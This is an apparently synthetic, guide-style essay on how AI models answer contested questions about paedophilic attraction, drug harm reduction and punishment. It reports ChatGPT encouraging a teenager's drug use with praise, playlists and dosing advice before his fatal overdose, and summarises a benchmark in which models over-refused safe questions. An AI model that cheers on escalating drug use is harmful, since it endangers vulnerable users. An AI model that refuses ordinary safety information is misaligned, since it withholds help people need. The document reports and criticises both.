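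The first sentence condemns the act, not the attraction, and would still be a complete answer if a screenshot cut off the rest. The reply mentions images because viewing them was the most common offence in the German follow-up, and some people who view them tell themselves they have hurt no one. A reader who was abused may need the second sentence more than anything else in the reply.

The second paragraph uses "don't seem to" because the evidence comes mostly from people's own accounts. "Some" is safer than Gemini's "many", which readers could take to mean most. The reply reports the disagreement about blame because it is a real moral dispute, and then states the responsibility that both sides accept.

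The answer leaves out the claim that stigma keeps people from getting help, because the evidence is mixed, the user did not ask about it, and in a short answer it would sound like a request for sympathy. If the user asks whether people with this attraction are evil, the assistant can say that having the attraction does not make someone evil and that abusing a child is a grave wrong. It can then add that fear of a therapist's reaction keeps some people from seeking help.

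The last paragraph offers help because a phone call takes little effort and the person may be desperate. It does not promise that treatment works, since nobody has shown that it prevents abuse. "Anonymous" describes only the helpline, and the assistant should not say the same of therapists, whose duty to report depends on the country. The paragraph also mentions worry about "someone else" because almost a third of the people who contacted Stop It Now in the British study were partners, relatives and others concerned about somebody they knew.

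## Drug use and harm reduction

Researchers have studied harm reduction for drug use much more than treatment for people attracted to children. But the term "harm reduction" covers measures as different as clean needles and decriminalisation, and the evidence for some is far better than for others. When someone asks whether harm reduction works, an assistant should answer separately for each measure.

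### How strong the evidence is

New Zealand's Mental Health and Wellbeing Commission's *Evidence brief* (2026) summarises a review of 274 studies and rates the evidence as follows.

| Measure | What it involves | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Needle exchange | sterile needles for people who inject | high |
| Methadone and buprenorphine | long-acting opioids that replace heroin or fentanyl | strong and consistent |
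| Naloxone | a medicine that reverses opioid overdoses | moderate |
| Supervised consumption sites | people take their own drugs near trained staff | moderate |
| Drug checking | chemical tests of what a drug contains | moderate |
| Prescribed supply | pharmaceutical drugs in place of street drugs | moderate, but highly variable |
| Decriminalisation and other alternatives to prosecution | no criminal penalty for possession, or referral to health services | low to moderate |

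The Commission started its ratings from GRADE, a standard scale that favours controlled trials, and then adjusted the results using its own judgement. Supervised consumption sites scored low on GRADE alone. The Commission also left out prevention and anything involving coercion, so the brief can't show whether those would work better. The Commission objects to treating drug use itself as a measure of harm, since not everyone who uses drugs is harmed. That is reasonable, but a person who thinks addiction is bad in itself would want it counted.

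**Needle exchange.** In a 2017 systematic review for Cochrane, Lucy Platt and colleagues found that people in Europe who regularly used needle exchanges were 76% less likely to catch hepatitis C. The combined results from all regions were too mixed to show a clear benefit. The studies were not randomised trials, and people who fetch clean needles may be more careful in other ways. The World Health Organization recommends needle exchange, and few specialists oppose it. But the economist Analisa Packham reported in 2022 that new American programmes reduced HIV diagnoses by up to 18% and were followed by more opioid deaths.

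Specialists agree most about treating opioid dependence with methadone and buprenorphine. Thomas Santo and colleagues (2021) combined 36 studies of about 750,000 people and found that patients' death rate during treatment was less than half their rate outside it. Some of the gap may arise because people drop out of treatment when their lives are already going badly. Both medicines have been on the World Health Organization's list of essential medicines since 2005.

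Specialists agree that naloxone revives people but disagree about how wider distribution affects deaths across a whole population. In Massachusetts, Alexander Walley and colleagues (2013) found 46% fewer opioid overdose deaths than expected in communities that had trained the most people to use it. The economists Jennifer Doleac and Anita Mukherjee found that state laws widening access did not reduce deaths overall and may have encouraged riskier use, while other economists who studied such laws found about 10% fewer deaths. In a large American trial published in 2024, researchers randomly assigned 67 communities to begin a package of naloxone, addiction treatment and safer prescribing either at once or later. Deaths were 9% lower in the communities that began at once, but this difference could easily be due to chance, and those communities had started fewer than half of their planned measures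 when the comparison year began.

**Supervised consumption sites.** Brandon Marshall and colleagues (2011) found that after a site opened in Vancouver in 2003, fatal overdoses within 500 metres of it fell by 35%, compared with 9% in the rest of the city. Staff can reverse an overdose that happens in front of them, but it is less certain that a few sites can lower deaths across a city, because most drug use happens elsewhere. The American Medical Association reflected this uncertainty in 2017 when it supported pilot sites rather than general adoption.

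Nazlee Maghsoudi and colleagues (2022) reviewed 90 studies of drug checking and found that people who get unexpected results often say they will discard the drug or take less of it. Few of the studies measured whether anyone avoided an overdose.

The evidence varies most for prescribed supply, because the term covers two very different practices. Several randomised trials support giving pharmaceutical heroin, in a clinic, to people whom methadone has not helped. The evidence is weaker for the "safer supply" that British Columbia introduced in 2020, which let people take prescribed opioids home. Amanda Slaunwhite and colleagues (2024) found that recipients were 61% less likely to die in the week after collecting the drugs than similar people who had received none. Hai Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found that opioid hospitalisations in the province rose by 33% after the policy began, with no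 clear change in deaths. Both findings could be true if the tablets protected the people who took them as prescribed and harmed others who bought them second-hand. Some Canadian addiction doctors asked the federal government to require supervised doses for that reason, and the province began doing so in 2025.

**Decriminalisation.** Official support for decriminalisation is stronger than the evidence for it. The heads of the United Nations agencies adopted a common position in 2018 that supports decriminalising possession for personal use, but the Mental Health and Wellbeing Commission gives legal reform its lowest rating. It says researchers have often measured only how many people use drugs, which is a poor measure of harm.

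### What the public supports

Public support varies between measures almost as much as the evidence does. In a 2023 poll by KFF, an American health research organisation, 90% of adults supported addiction treatment centres in their community and 82% supported free naloxone in places such as bars and fire stations, but only 45% supported supervised consumption sites. In a 2017 survey by Emma McGinty and colleagues, 39% of Americans supported needle exchange and 29% supported legal consumption sites. Experts and the public therefore disagree most clearly about needle exchange, because the evidence for it is among the strongest and most respondents did not support it.

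Elsewhere the public has sometimes agreed with the specialists. In a 2019 government survey, 57% of Australians supported drug checking. In 2008, 68% of Swiss voters approved a law that made heroin prescription permanent, with the drug taken in a clinic under a doctor's supervision. On the same day, 63% rejected decriminalising cannabis, a much milder drug, so the votes did not simply reflect a general view for or against leniency.

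### The moral objections

People who complain that harm reduction condones drug use often predict that free needles and supervised injection rooms will lead more people to take drugs. The Commission says the evidence doesn't support this. A stronger version of the complaint doesn't depend on that prediction. It is that a nurse who hands a man a needle and watches him inject is helping him do something that may be destroying him. The usual reply, that hospitals treat smokers without condoning smoking, is incomplete because treating a smoker's lungs doesn't help him smoke. A better reply is that the man will inject anyway, and the nurse is there to keep him alive and can offer him treatment on the same visit. Someone may accept all of this and still think public money should not pay for it.

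The objection about public disorder is easier to test. Aaron Chalfin and colleagues (2023) compared the areas around New York's two supervised sites with areas around needle exchanges and found no significant rise in crime or in calls to the police about disorder. But police enforcement against drug possession near the sites fell by about 83%, so arrest figures can't show whether open drug use increased. The drop in enforcement has less effect on the figures for calls and violent crime.

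Even if a consumption site leaves average crime unchanged, it may be unfair to its neighbours. Sites usually open where people already use drugs, which tends to be in poorer districts, so families there live with any trouble while the whole city benefits. In July 2023 a stray bullet killed Karolina Huebner-Makurat, a mother of two, during a fight outside a Toronto health centre that housed a consumption site. Ontario later closed sites within 200 metres of schools and child-care centres. One death can't show that the sites raise the risk of violence. But a parent on that street could accept the findings of every study and still ask why her children should bear a risk that wealthier districts have refused.

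People who value abstinence argue that addiction takes away people's ability to run their own lives, and that a service which only makes addiction less deadly does too little. Many people who use drugs agree. In a study published in 2004, Neil McKeganey and colleagues asked 1,007 people starting drug treatment in Scotland what they hoped to change. 57% named only abstinence, and fewer than 1% named safer drug use. This is good evidence against the assumption that abstinence is a goal outsiders impose. But the finding doesn't show how to achieve abstinence, and someone who dies of an overdose can't recover later. The Commission points out that treatment can aim at abstinence and include harm reduction, provided the patient has a real choice of goal.

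### Oregon and British Columbia

In November 2020, 58% of Oregon voters chose to decriminalise possession of small amounts of drugs. From February 2021, people caught with drugs received a $100 ticket, which they could cancel by calling a hotline for a health screening. State auditors reported that the hotline received 119 calls in its first 15 months. Money for new treatment services arrived late. Meanwhile, fentanyl was spreading through the state, and opioid overdose deaths more than tripled between 2019 and 2022. In August 2023, an Emerson College poll found that 56% of Oregonians wanted to repeal the measure completely. In 2024, large majorities in both chambers of the legislature voted to restore criminal penalties.

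British Columbia began a three-year trial in January 2023 that allowed adults to carry small amounts of some drugs. The province soon tried to restrict drug use in public places, but a court suspended the law after a nurses' group argued that it would push people to use alone. In April 2024 a deputy chief of the Vancouver police told a parliamentary committee that someone smoking crack cocaine beside a family on a beach was not a police matter. The following month, at the province's request, the federal government made possession in public places a crime again. The province let the rest of the trial lapse in January 2026.

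Politicians in both places were responding to public anger, although voters did not reverse either policy themselves. Some of that anger rested on the factual belief that decriminalisation had caused more deaths. The evidence for this in Oregon is weak. Noah Spencer, an economist, estimated in 2023 that the measure caused 182 extra deaths in 2021. Spruha Joshi and colleagues found no link in the first year, and when Michael Zoorob and colleagues (2024) took account of when fentanyl reached each state, the apparent effect disappeared. Many Oregonians probably blamed the law for deaths that fentanyl caused, which was an understandable mistake because the two arrived together.

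The public also saw things that these studies of deaths did not measure, such as whether people felt able to take a child to the park or wait at a bus stop. When British Columbia first retreated from decriminalization, it restored penalties for possession in public but left possession at home legal, which suggests how much these concerns mattered. That would have been an odd choice if deaths had been the main worry, because people who overdose at home are often alone.

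Much of the remaining disagreement is about values. Someone can believe that decriminalisation left the death rate unchanged and spared thousands of people a criminal record, and still think that shared public spaces matter more. Others had voted for treatment and felt that the state had only issued tickets. Decriminalisation was the measure with the weakest evidence to begin with, so abandoning it was hardly a rejection of science. An assistant should correct both the claim that Oregon's experience proved harm reduction kills people and the claim that Oregon abandoned a policy that worked.

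### HRIPBench

With drugs, an assistant must also decide whether to give safety information at all. That depends partly on whether it gets the information right. Wang, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *HRIPBench*, tested 11 language models on 2,160 questions of three kinds:

- 1,638 questions ask whether something is safe, such as driving after taking a particular drug, and need a yes or no.
- 372 ask for a number, such as how long a drug takes to act.
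- 150 ask how risky it is to mix two substances.

Each model answered once from its own knowledge and once with passages retrieved from harm reduction websites.

No model reached 90% on the yes-or-no questions when answering from its own knowledge. Ten scored between 82% and 89%, and a medical model called OpenBio-70B scored 59% because it answered "no" to nearly everything. The others also leaned towards caution. GPT-4.1 got 88% right, and its published error rates imply about 197 mistakes. It called something unsafe that the websites consider safe in roughly 174 of them, and gave false reassurance in only about 23.

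The models did much worse with numbers, often scoring below 60% even when Wang and colleagues allowed a margin of error. One model recommended an amount well above the figure in the source. The models tended to exaggerate the danger of drug combinations, but one described a potentially fatal combination as low risk under medical supervision. Giving the models retrieved passages eliminated the worst underestimates of combination risk but made milder ones more common.

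These scores measure agreement with harm reduction websites, not whether anyone came to harm. GPT-4o-mini, one of the 11 models tested, wrote most of the questions and answers from those websites, and the retrieved passages came from the same sources, so the second round resembled an open-book exam. Wang and colleagues also count a refusal as a failure, which assumes that any answer is better than none. Much more capable models have since replaced all 11, so the percentages are a poor guide to what an assistant gets right today. Each question was also asked on its own, but the greatest danger may come in long conversations.

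In 2025, researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as teenagers and asked ChatGPT about drugs and other dangerous subjects. PBS reported that ChatGPT volunteered further information nearly half the time, including playlists for a drug-fuelled party. A model could do this and still score perfectly on HRIPBench. In *AI applications in supporting online vulnerable communities*, Wang (2026) built an assistant for people who use drugs. Moderators of online drug forums thought it was more effective than the automated tools already on Reddit, though the evaluation also found risks that call for clear limits and human oversight.

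### The death of Sam Nelson

Sam Nelson, a psychology student from California, died of an overdose on 31 May 2025, aged 19. SFGATE's *A Calif. teen trusted ChatGPT for drug advice* (2026) is based on 18 months of his conversations with ChatGPT, which his mother, Leila Turner-Scott, gave to reporters.

In November 2023, Nelson asked how much of a legal herbal drug would get him high, saying he wanted to avoid an overdose. ChatGPT refused to discuss it and told him to see a health professional. "Hopefully I don't overdose then," he replied, and closed the page. Later versions of ChatGPT gave him amounts, suggested music to go with the drugs, and once wrote "Hell yes" before recommending that he take more for stronger hallucinations. When he planned to increase the amount next time, ChatGPT praised his "good harm reduction instincts".

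Two weeks before Nelson died, a friend used his account to message ChatGPT about a massive overdose. ChatGPT correctly said that his life was in danger and urged him to get emergency help. Over the next ten hours, its answers became more permissive. When Nelson asked about blurred vision and said he did not want to hear about the dangers, ChatGPT mentioned that the drugs could be slowing his nervous system but told him the effect was normal and would probably pass. Craig Smolin, a toxicologist at the University of California, San Francisco, told SFGATE that he would have refused to answer without discussing the dangers.

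On his last night Nelson asked whether a second drug would relieve the nausea from the first. ChatGPT warned that the combination was dangerous and said to take the second drug only if he hadn't taken other depressants such as alcohol. It then recommended an amount and offered more help if he still felt sick. The toxicology report found both drugs and alcohol, and concluded that together they had probably stopped his breathing. He hadn't followed the condition about alcohol, but drinking makes such a condition harder to follow, and ChatGPT could have asked whether he had been drinking.

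His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 12 May 2026. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) lists claims including defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. The parents also allege that ChatGPT practised medicine without a licence. Insurance Journal's *California Suit Claims OpenAI Chatbot Gave Advice That Led to Fatal Overdose* (2026) reports their allegations that OpenAI rushed out GPT-4o without necessary safety testing and that the model gave Nelson instructions for obtaining illegal drugs. They want damages and a pause to ChatGPT Health, a service that gives advice based on users' medical records.

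The published logs don't fully support some of the claims. One of the family's lawyers says in Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death* that ChatGPT did not offer "even the most basic warning that the mix could be fatal". In the logs, ChatGPT called the mix dangerous, though the published extracts from that night contain no warning that he could die. A court would also have to decide whether the advice caused the death, given the alcohol and the possibility that he had taken a stronger drug related to the first one.

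OpenAI called the death heartbreaking. In the statement quoted in CBS News' *Their son died of a drug overdose after consulting ChatGPT*, it said that the version Nelson used is no longer available, that ChatGPT "is not a substitute for medical or mental health care", and that today's safeguards can identify distress and guide users to real-world help. The statement doesn't address whether the advice was wrong. No ruling on the parents' claims had been reported by early December 2026. Other families' lawsuits over deaths were still before a San Francisco court at that time, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

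Turner-Scott told CBS News that ChatGPT can stop a conversation, and that OpenAI had removed the programming that made it do so. Ending every conversation about illicit drugs would have prevented the encouragement. It would also have cut off the friend who asked for help with an overdose, and repeated the refusal Nelson got in 2023, when he was asking how to stay safe. If ChatGPT had kept refusing, he might have given up, asked on a forum or guessed.

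### A pharmacist's duties

One legal proposal is to hold assistants to duties like those that American courts have placed on pharmacists. Courts once tended to treat a pharmacist as someone who simply filled the doctor's order. Several later decisions went further:

- In *Riff v. Morgan Pharmacy* (1986), a Pennsylvania court held a pharmacy partly responsible after it filled a prescription that gave no maximum dose and the patient took too much.
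- In *Hooks SuperX v. McLaughlin* (1994), Indiana's highest court held that a pharmacist must stop refilling a prescription for a dangerous drug if the customer is using it up unreasonably fast.
- In *Happel v. Wal-Mart* (2002), the highest court in Illinois found a duty to warn a customer whose allergy was already in the pharmacy's computer.
- In *Cottam v. CVS Pharmacy* (2002), the highest court in Massachusetts upheld a verdict against a pharmacy whose leaflet listed some side effects but left out a serious one.

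An assistant that followed these rules would use what the user had already told it, warn about the main danger whenever it discussed a drug, notice when someone's use was escalating, and refuse clearly dangerous requests without ending the conversation. It could explain the signs of an overdose, but not how to buy or make illegal drugs. On Nelson's last night, it would have declined to give an amount, explained that nausea can be a warning sign, and directed him to a poison helpline. The proposal would not require developers to monitor users, because the duty to warn covers only what the assistant already knows.

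The comparison has limits. A pharmacist sells a prescribed drug of known strength, can see whether the customer is swaying, and can refuse to hand the drug over. An assistant can withhold only information, and the user may already have the pills. The proposal recommends comparing an assistant with the forums and friends people would otherwise consult, not with a clinician. That is the right comparison, but researchers have not yet measured where people go after an assistant refuses them, or whether they come to more harm there.

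### Harm reduction workers' doubts

Several harm reduction workers interviewed for Filter's *Harm Reduction Without Humans?* were wary of chatbots that give drug advice, even though these are anonymous and always available. Lana Durjava of the International Network of People Who Use Drugs objected that a chatbot draws on unknown sources, gives advice too general for a particular person, and feels no responsibility if it is wrong. She wants human vetting, and she wants people who use drugs to be involved at every stage of design.

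Brenda Curtis, a researcher at the US National Institutes of Health, worries that chatbots' polite tone hides their errors. Readers who can't assess medical advice tend to judge it by its tone. In a 2024 study she co-wrote, clinicians often rated chatbots' answers to questions from recovery forums as warm and high in quality, but some of the answers gave wrong helpline numbers or endorsed withdrawing from a drug at home when unsupervised withdrawal can be fatal.

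The British charity Cranstoun has tried a narrower design with Drugbot, which it developed with a health technology company and at first allowed only professionals to use. Drugbot avoids questions about buying or making drugs, and directs users to human services if they mention signs of overdose, wounds or injecting for the first time. Filter's coverage of Drugbot gives no evidence on whether it reduces harm to its users. Drugbot's restrictions are sensible for a specialist service, but most people will ask the general assistant they already have.

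### Endorsing, informing and encouraging

An assistant can endorse a drug policy, inform a person at risk, or encourage someone to take drugs. Critics and defenders of chatbots often argue as though doing one of these meant doing the others.

When a user asks the policy question of whether their city should open a supervised consumption site, the assistant should report the evidence from Vancouver and New York, including its gaps, and describe the objections of neighbours and people who value abstinence. It has no expert basis for telling the user how much disorder to accept in order to save a life.

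A person who is about to take a drug needs information, whatever the assistant or anyone else thinks of drug policy. Someone who opposes every supervised consumption site can still tell a stranger how to recognise an overdose. In one of the Commission's invented case studies, a student takes several sedating medicines, and a flatmate hears loud snoring and gurgling, assumes the student is drunk and closes the door. An assistant could have told the flatmate beforehand that those sounds can be signs of an overdose, without endorsing drug use or any drug policy.

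Encouragement makes someone more likely to take a drug, or to take more of it. ChatGPT encouraged Nelson with playlists and praise for his plans, even when it used the vocabulary of harm reduction. An assistant can test a sentence by asking how it would affect someone who is still deciding whether to take a drug. "Don't be alone" makes drug use safer without making it more attractive, whereas "that's a smart plan" adds no safety. "You'll probably be fine" is harder to classify because it sounds like information but can work as permission. An assistant should not say it without knowing much more than a chat can reveal.

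Recommending an amount is the hardest case, because a person who wants to avoid an overdose has a good reason to ask. Models' low scores for numbers on HRIPBench were one reason to refuse, though better models may remove that reason. But no model can know how strong an illegal pill is, or what else the user has taken and forgotten to mention. A precise figure suggests that someone has checked these things. An assistant should therefore decline to recommend an amount but keep talking about the danger.

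Suppose a user writes that a friend has given him some pills, that he plans to take them tonight, and asks whether that's all right. The assistant could reply:

> It's risky, because nobody can tell by looking what's in a pill. The safest choice is not to take them, and I can't give you a safe amount. If you do take them, it's safer to have someone sober with you, keep naloxone nearby if you can get it, and not add alcohol or anything else. If someone won't wake up, is breathing slowly, or is snoring or gurgling strangely, they need an ambulance straight away. Have you taken anything already today?

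The reply answers his question without commenting on his character, and a parent who thinks all drug use is wrong could give the same advice. It ends with the question that ChatGPT could have asked Nelson. If the user says he has already taken something and feels unwell, the assistant should tell him to call a poison helpline or an ambulance before discussing anything else. It should do so even if he asks, as Nelson did, not to hear about the dangers.

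## Crime and punishment

What people deserve matters more in disputes about punishment than in those about drugs or preventing abuse. People who oppose lenient sentences often predict more crime, but many of them mainly believe that serious offenders deserve serious punishment, regardless of the evidence on reoffending.

People seem to rely on desert even when they say they care about deterrence. In experiments published in 2002, Kevin Carlsmith, John Darley and Paul Robinson asked people to sentence offenders in short written cases. They varied the seriousness of the wrong, which matters for desert, and the difficulty of detecting the crime, which matters for deterrence because a crime that police rarely solve needs a heavier penalty to put people off. Participants gave much longer sentences for more serious wrongs, but the difficulty of detection made little difference.

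Desert also limits how severely people may be punished. In 2003 the US Supreme Court upheld a sentence of 25 years to life for Gary Ewing, a repeat offender who had stolen three golf clubs. Someone who believes in desert can object that nobody deserves this for stealing golf clubs, even if such sentences reduce crime. Researchers can also estimate how often courts punish people who deserve no punishment at all. Samuel Gross and colleagues estimated in 2014 that at least 4% of people sentenced to death in the United States are innocent.

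### Registries and residence restrictions

Every American state requires people convicted of certain sexual offences to register their address with the police. Most states also publish the details online or alert neighbours, which researchers call notification.

*The effectiveness of Sex Offender Registration and Notification* (Zgoba and Mitchell, 2021) combined 18 studies of whether registration and notification laws reduce reoffending. On average, the odds of reoffending were about 4% lower under the laws (odds ratio 0.962), but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.685 to 1.351. The result is therefore consistent with anything from a cut in the odds of almost a third to an increase of about a third.

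Zgoba and Mitchell concluded that the laws have no effect, which goes further than their data allow. Seven studies found less reoffending, five found more, and six found no clear difference. One of the five found that the odds of rearrest were 25 times higher under the laws, which is hard to believe as an effect of registration. Leaving that study out and weighting the other 17 equally gives an odds ratio of about 0.79, with a range from roughly 0.6 to 1.05. That would be a worthwhile reduction, though chance could still explain it. Flattery and Noel (2020) gave a fairer summary when they called the research "indeterminate" in *Sex Offender Registration and Notification Policies*, a review for the US Justice Department.

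Most of these studies treat registration and notification as one policy. The economists J. J. Prescott and Jonah Rockoff separated them in a 2011 study, and Prescott presented the results to a wider audience in *Do Sex Offender Registries Make Us Less Safe?* (2012). They used 328,260 sexual offences reported in 15 states, which had introduced the laws at different times. (Zgoba and Mitchell's total of 474,640 people mistakenly includes these offences.) For each extra person on the register per 10,000 residents, reported offences fell by about 1%. The fall was clearest for offences by neighbours and acquaintances, perhaps because the police knew who lived nearby.

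Notification had two opposing effects. It seemed to deter people who were not on the register, who may have feared exposure, but this benefit shrank as the register grew. If *R* is the number of registered people per 10,000 residents, adding notification changed the yearly number of offences per 10,000 residents by about

−1.17 + 0.082 × *R*.

With five registered people per 10,000 residents, notification prevented about 0.8 offences, compared with an average of 9.2. The two effects cancelled out at about 14 registered people per 10,000. The United States now has about 28 per 10,000, but the formula is based on 15 states some two decades ago and may no longer hold.

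Prescott and Rockoff suggest that people who lose their work, home and friends through public exposure have less to lose by offending again. Their estimate of deterrence is fairly fragile, since it fell by more than half when they allowed for a separate trend in each state. Their data also covered only reported offences. Still, their study is the best evidence for treating a police register and a public website as different policies.

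The evidence on residence restrictions, which forbid registered people to live near places such as schools and parks, is more consistent. *Residential Proximity & Sex Offense Recidivism in Minnesota* (Minnesota Department of Corrections, 2007) examined 224 men who had left prison between 1990 and 2002 and later returned for a new sexual offence. In none of these new offences had the man approached a child directly near a school, park or similar place within a mile of his home. Half of the men had reached the victim through someone else, often by starting a relationship with a woman who had children.

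Prison Legal News' *Sex Offender Residence Restrictions Have Non-Existent Effect on Recidivism* reports a Florida comparison of 165 people rearrested for a sex crime with 165 similar people who were not. How close they lived to schools and day-care centres did not explain why some were rearrested and others were not. Neither study could include unreported offences, but both suggest that residence restrictions guard against a rare kind of crime.

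### Longer sentences and the chance of being caught

Criminologists broadly agree that raising the chance of being caught deters more crime than lengthening sentences that are already long. Durlauf and Nagin, an economist and a criminologist, found little evidence that making punishment harsher deters much crime, but substantial evidence that making it more likely does. Much of that evidence comes from studies linking a greater police presence to less crime.

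The reason may be that people care less about the distant future. Suppose someone thinking of committing a crime multiplies the chance of prison by the length of the sentence. Doubling either would then deter him equally. But if each year in prison matters to him only 80% as much as the year before, a ten-year sentence feels like about 4.5 years and a twenty-year sentence like about 4.9. Doubling the sentence then adds only 11% to the deterrent, while doubling the chance of prison still doubles the deterrent. The 80% is invented, but any strong preference for the present has a similar effect.

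*The Impact of Long Sentences on Public Safety* (Przybylski, Maki and colleagues, 2022) reviews about five decades of research. Some of it shows that harsher sentences can deter crime. Under California's "three strikes" law, people with two strikes faced 25 years to life for a third, and one study found that their arrests fell by 17% to 20%. A broader review of such laws found no consistent effect.

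Longer sentences don't seem to make people less likely to reoffend after release. In one meta-analysis, 29% of those who served an average of 30 months reoffended, compared with 26% of those who served 13 months. But the US Sentencing Commission found that, among more than 25,000 federal prisoners, those serving ten years or more were 29% to 45% less likely to reoffend. Nobody assigned these sentences at random, so hidden differences between the groups could explain either result.

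Prison also prevents crime by keeping people off the streets, whether or not it deters anyone. This benefit shrinks as prisoners age. Of the people released from federal prisons in 2005, 65% of those under 30 were rearrested within eight years, but only 16% of those aged 60 or over. The benefit may also be small for drug dealing, because someone else usually takes the dealer's place.

The evidence that certain punishment deters crime also has gaps. Przybylski and colleagues describe a programme that gave people on probation swift, short spells in custody for breaking the rules. Only 9% had their probation revoked, compared with 31% of a comparison group. But when Pamela Lattimore and colleagues (2016) tested a similar approach in a randomised trial in four other states, they found no significant difference in rearrests. An assistant can say that the risk of being caught generally deters more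 than a longer sentence, but not that every programme that makes punishment more certain works.

### The death penalty and murder rates

In 1975 the economist Isaac Ehrlich estimated that each execution in the United States prevented about eight murders. Hashem Dezhbakhsh and colleagues put the figure at 18 in 2003. John Donohue and Justin Wolfers then reanalysed several such studies and found that small changes in method could make the effect disappear or turn it into an increase in murders. They also pointed out that murder rates in Canada, which has executed nobody since 1962, had risen and fallen much as they had in the United States.

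In 2012 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that the existing studies could not show whether the death penalty lowers the murder rate, raises it or leaves it unchanged. States execute few people, and murder rates vary a great deal for other reasons. The committee also criticised researchers for ignoring the alternative punishment, usually life imprisonment. A study that leaves this out can't show what execution adds. Researchers also did not know how potential murderers judge their chance of being executed.

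In a survey published by Michael Radelet and Traci Lacock in 2009, 88% of leading American criminologists said that the death penalty does not deter murder. They may be right, but a lack of good evidence for deterrence doesn't prove that there is none. An assistant should say that nobody has shown the death penalty to deter murder better than long imprisonment does.

This uncertainty matters less to the public debate than one might expect. In a 2021 Pew Research Center survey, 60% of American adults favoured the death penalty for murder, but only 35% thought it deterred serious crime, so at least a quarter of adults supported it without believing that it deters. The survey also found that 64% considered it morally justified for murder and 78% saw some risk of executing an innocent person.

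### What the public wants

Support for registries is also more common than the belief that they work. *Public Perceptions Toward Community Management Policies for Individuals Convicted of Sexual Offenses* (Sánchez de Ribera, Christensen and colleagues, 2023) combined 31 surveys, mostly American. On average, 76% of people supported policies such as registration, notification and residence restrictions, 61% thought they worked, and only 36% had looked at a registry. The surveys varied widely in their results, and none met the reviewers' standard for acceptable quality.

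In a 2007 survey of Florida residents by Jill Levenson and colleagues, 73% said they would support such policies even without scientific evidence that they reduce abuse. Some may think offenders deserve exposure. Others may want to take precautions while the evidence is incomplete, which is reasonable when the danger is to a child.

People often support harsh punishments in general but choose milder ones when they judge a particular case or are offered an alternative. In a 1996 study in Ohio, Brandon Applegate and colleagues found that 88% of respondents supported a three-strikes law, but only 17% chose a life sentence for specific offenders whom the law would cover. A 2019 Gallup poll found that 56% of Americans favoured the death penalty for murder, but only 36% preferred it when the choice was between execution and life without parole.

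Kate Warner and colleagues asked 698 jurors in Tasmania to suggest a sentence before the judge announced one. More than half chose a milder sentence than the judge did, and when they learned the judge's sentence, 90% called it appropriate. Many of the same jurors thought courts in general were too lenient. People who answer a general question may be picturing the worst offender they have read about, while jurors have spent days hearing about a particular person.

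An assistant that reports "most people want tougher sentences" should add that people's answers often change with the details of the case. These studies don't show that the public actually agrees with criminologists, since a juror can choose a mild sentence because she thinks the offender deserves no more.

### The American Law Institute and the attorneys general

The American Law Institute publishes model laws that states can adopt. Ellman (2021), a law professor who helped shape its policy on registries, says its members are leading lawyers, judges and academics. They are experts on law, but most are not crime researchers.

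In its draft on sexual offences, the American Law Institute (2022) proposed closing public registries and reserving the information mainly for the police. It argued that exposure makes it harder for registered people to find homes and jobs, which makes them more likely to reoffend. It also said that "all the available evidence" showed no reduction in reoffending. This was an overstatement, because several studies had found a reduction, and Prescott and Rockoff had found one from police registration.

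The Institute did not propose abolishing registries altogether, partly because no legislature would listen when public support rested on "emotions and intuitions not easily dislodged". It also thought most of the damage came from features that hardly exist outside the United States, such as unrestricted public access.

State attorneys general, most of whom are elected, objected. In December 2021, 37 of them signed the National Association of Attorneys General's *ALI Model Penal Code on Sexual Assault and Related Offenses* (2021), a letter accusing the Institute of favouring offenders over their victims' safety. The signatories came from both parties and included Austin Knudsen of Montana, who later complained to Google about Gemini. The draft then required registration for only five of 18 categories of offence, and for none that involved producing child abuse images.

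The objections had some effect. *Following Delays, American Law Institute Gives Final Approval to Model Penal Code* (Ellman, 2022) reports that the Institute made more offences registrable and kept existing registration duties for crimes outside the draft, including producing abuse images. The chief drafter had found it hard to defend dropping registration for such a serious crime. The elected officials had noticed this fault in the draft when the experts had not.

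In May 2022, 35 attorneys general complained in a second letter, the National Association of Attorneys General's *ALI Model Penal Code on Sexual Assault and Related Offenses* (2022), that organisations working with children would still be unable to check applicants. But the draft put to the American Law Institute's members that month did let such organisations get background checks through a state agency. Neither letter cites a study of whether public registries prevent offences. The members rejected a proposal to restore the public website and approved the draft. The Institute's project page, *Sexual Assault and Related Offenses*, says that people may cite the text as the Institute's position until the official version appears.

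Other groups criticised the proposal as either too lenient or too harsh. PR Newswire's *Collective Liberty and NCOSE Among Over 50 Organizations and U.S. Government Oppose* (2022) lists women's groups and organisations for survivors of sexual violence among those who thought the wider draft weakened the law. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers wanted no registries at all, according to its *Comments to ALI on Draft Model Penal Code on Sex Offender Registries* (2021).

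Much of the disagreement over public sex offender registries depends on whether they are a punishment. In 2003 the US Supreme Court held that Alaska's registry was a safety measure, not a punishment. If a registry's purpose is safety, evidence that it doesn't make people safer counts heavily against it. A supporter can reply that offenders deserve the exposure, but that would make the registry a punishment, and the time offenders spend on it should then depend on the seriousness of the crime.

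The attorneys general could also argue that parents are entitled to know about a danger near their children, whatever the average effect. The Institute's evidence doesn't rebut that claim, but a narrower policy might satisfy it. In England and Wales, for example, a parent can ask the police whether a particular person with access to their child has a record of child sexual offences, and the police decide whether to tell them.

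### Whether the law loses compliance when it ignores intuitions

Robinson, a law professor, and Darley, a psychologist, argue that even people who care only about reducing crime should pay attention to what the public thinks offenders deserve. Their argument, which they set out in *The Utility of Desert* (1997) and later work, runs roughly as follows:

1. Most people obey the law mainly because they think it is right to do so and fear what others would think, not because they fear prison.
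2. The law can influence what people think is right only if they trust its moral judgement.
3. People lose that trust when courts regularly punish much more or much less than they think an offender deserves.
4. They then become less willing to obey the law, report crimes and give evidence.
5. So ignoring shared intuitions about justice can increase crime.

If this is correct, public intuition matters for its practical effects as well as its moral content. A reform that most people find too lenient could prevent some offenders from reoffending but make other people less willing to obey the law. Excessive punishment, such as a life sentence for a minor theft, might also reduce trust in the law.

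Some experimental evidence supports the argument. In a 2005 study, Janice Nadler found that people who had read about laws they were likely to consider unjust said they were more willing to break unrelated laws. But saying this in an experiment is easier than breaking a law, and reading about such laws once may have little lasting effect.

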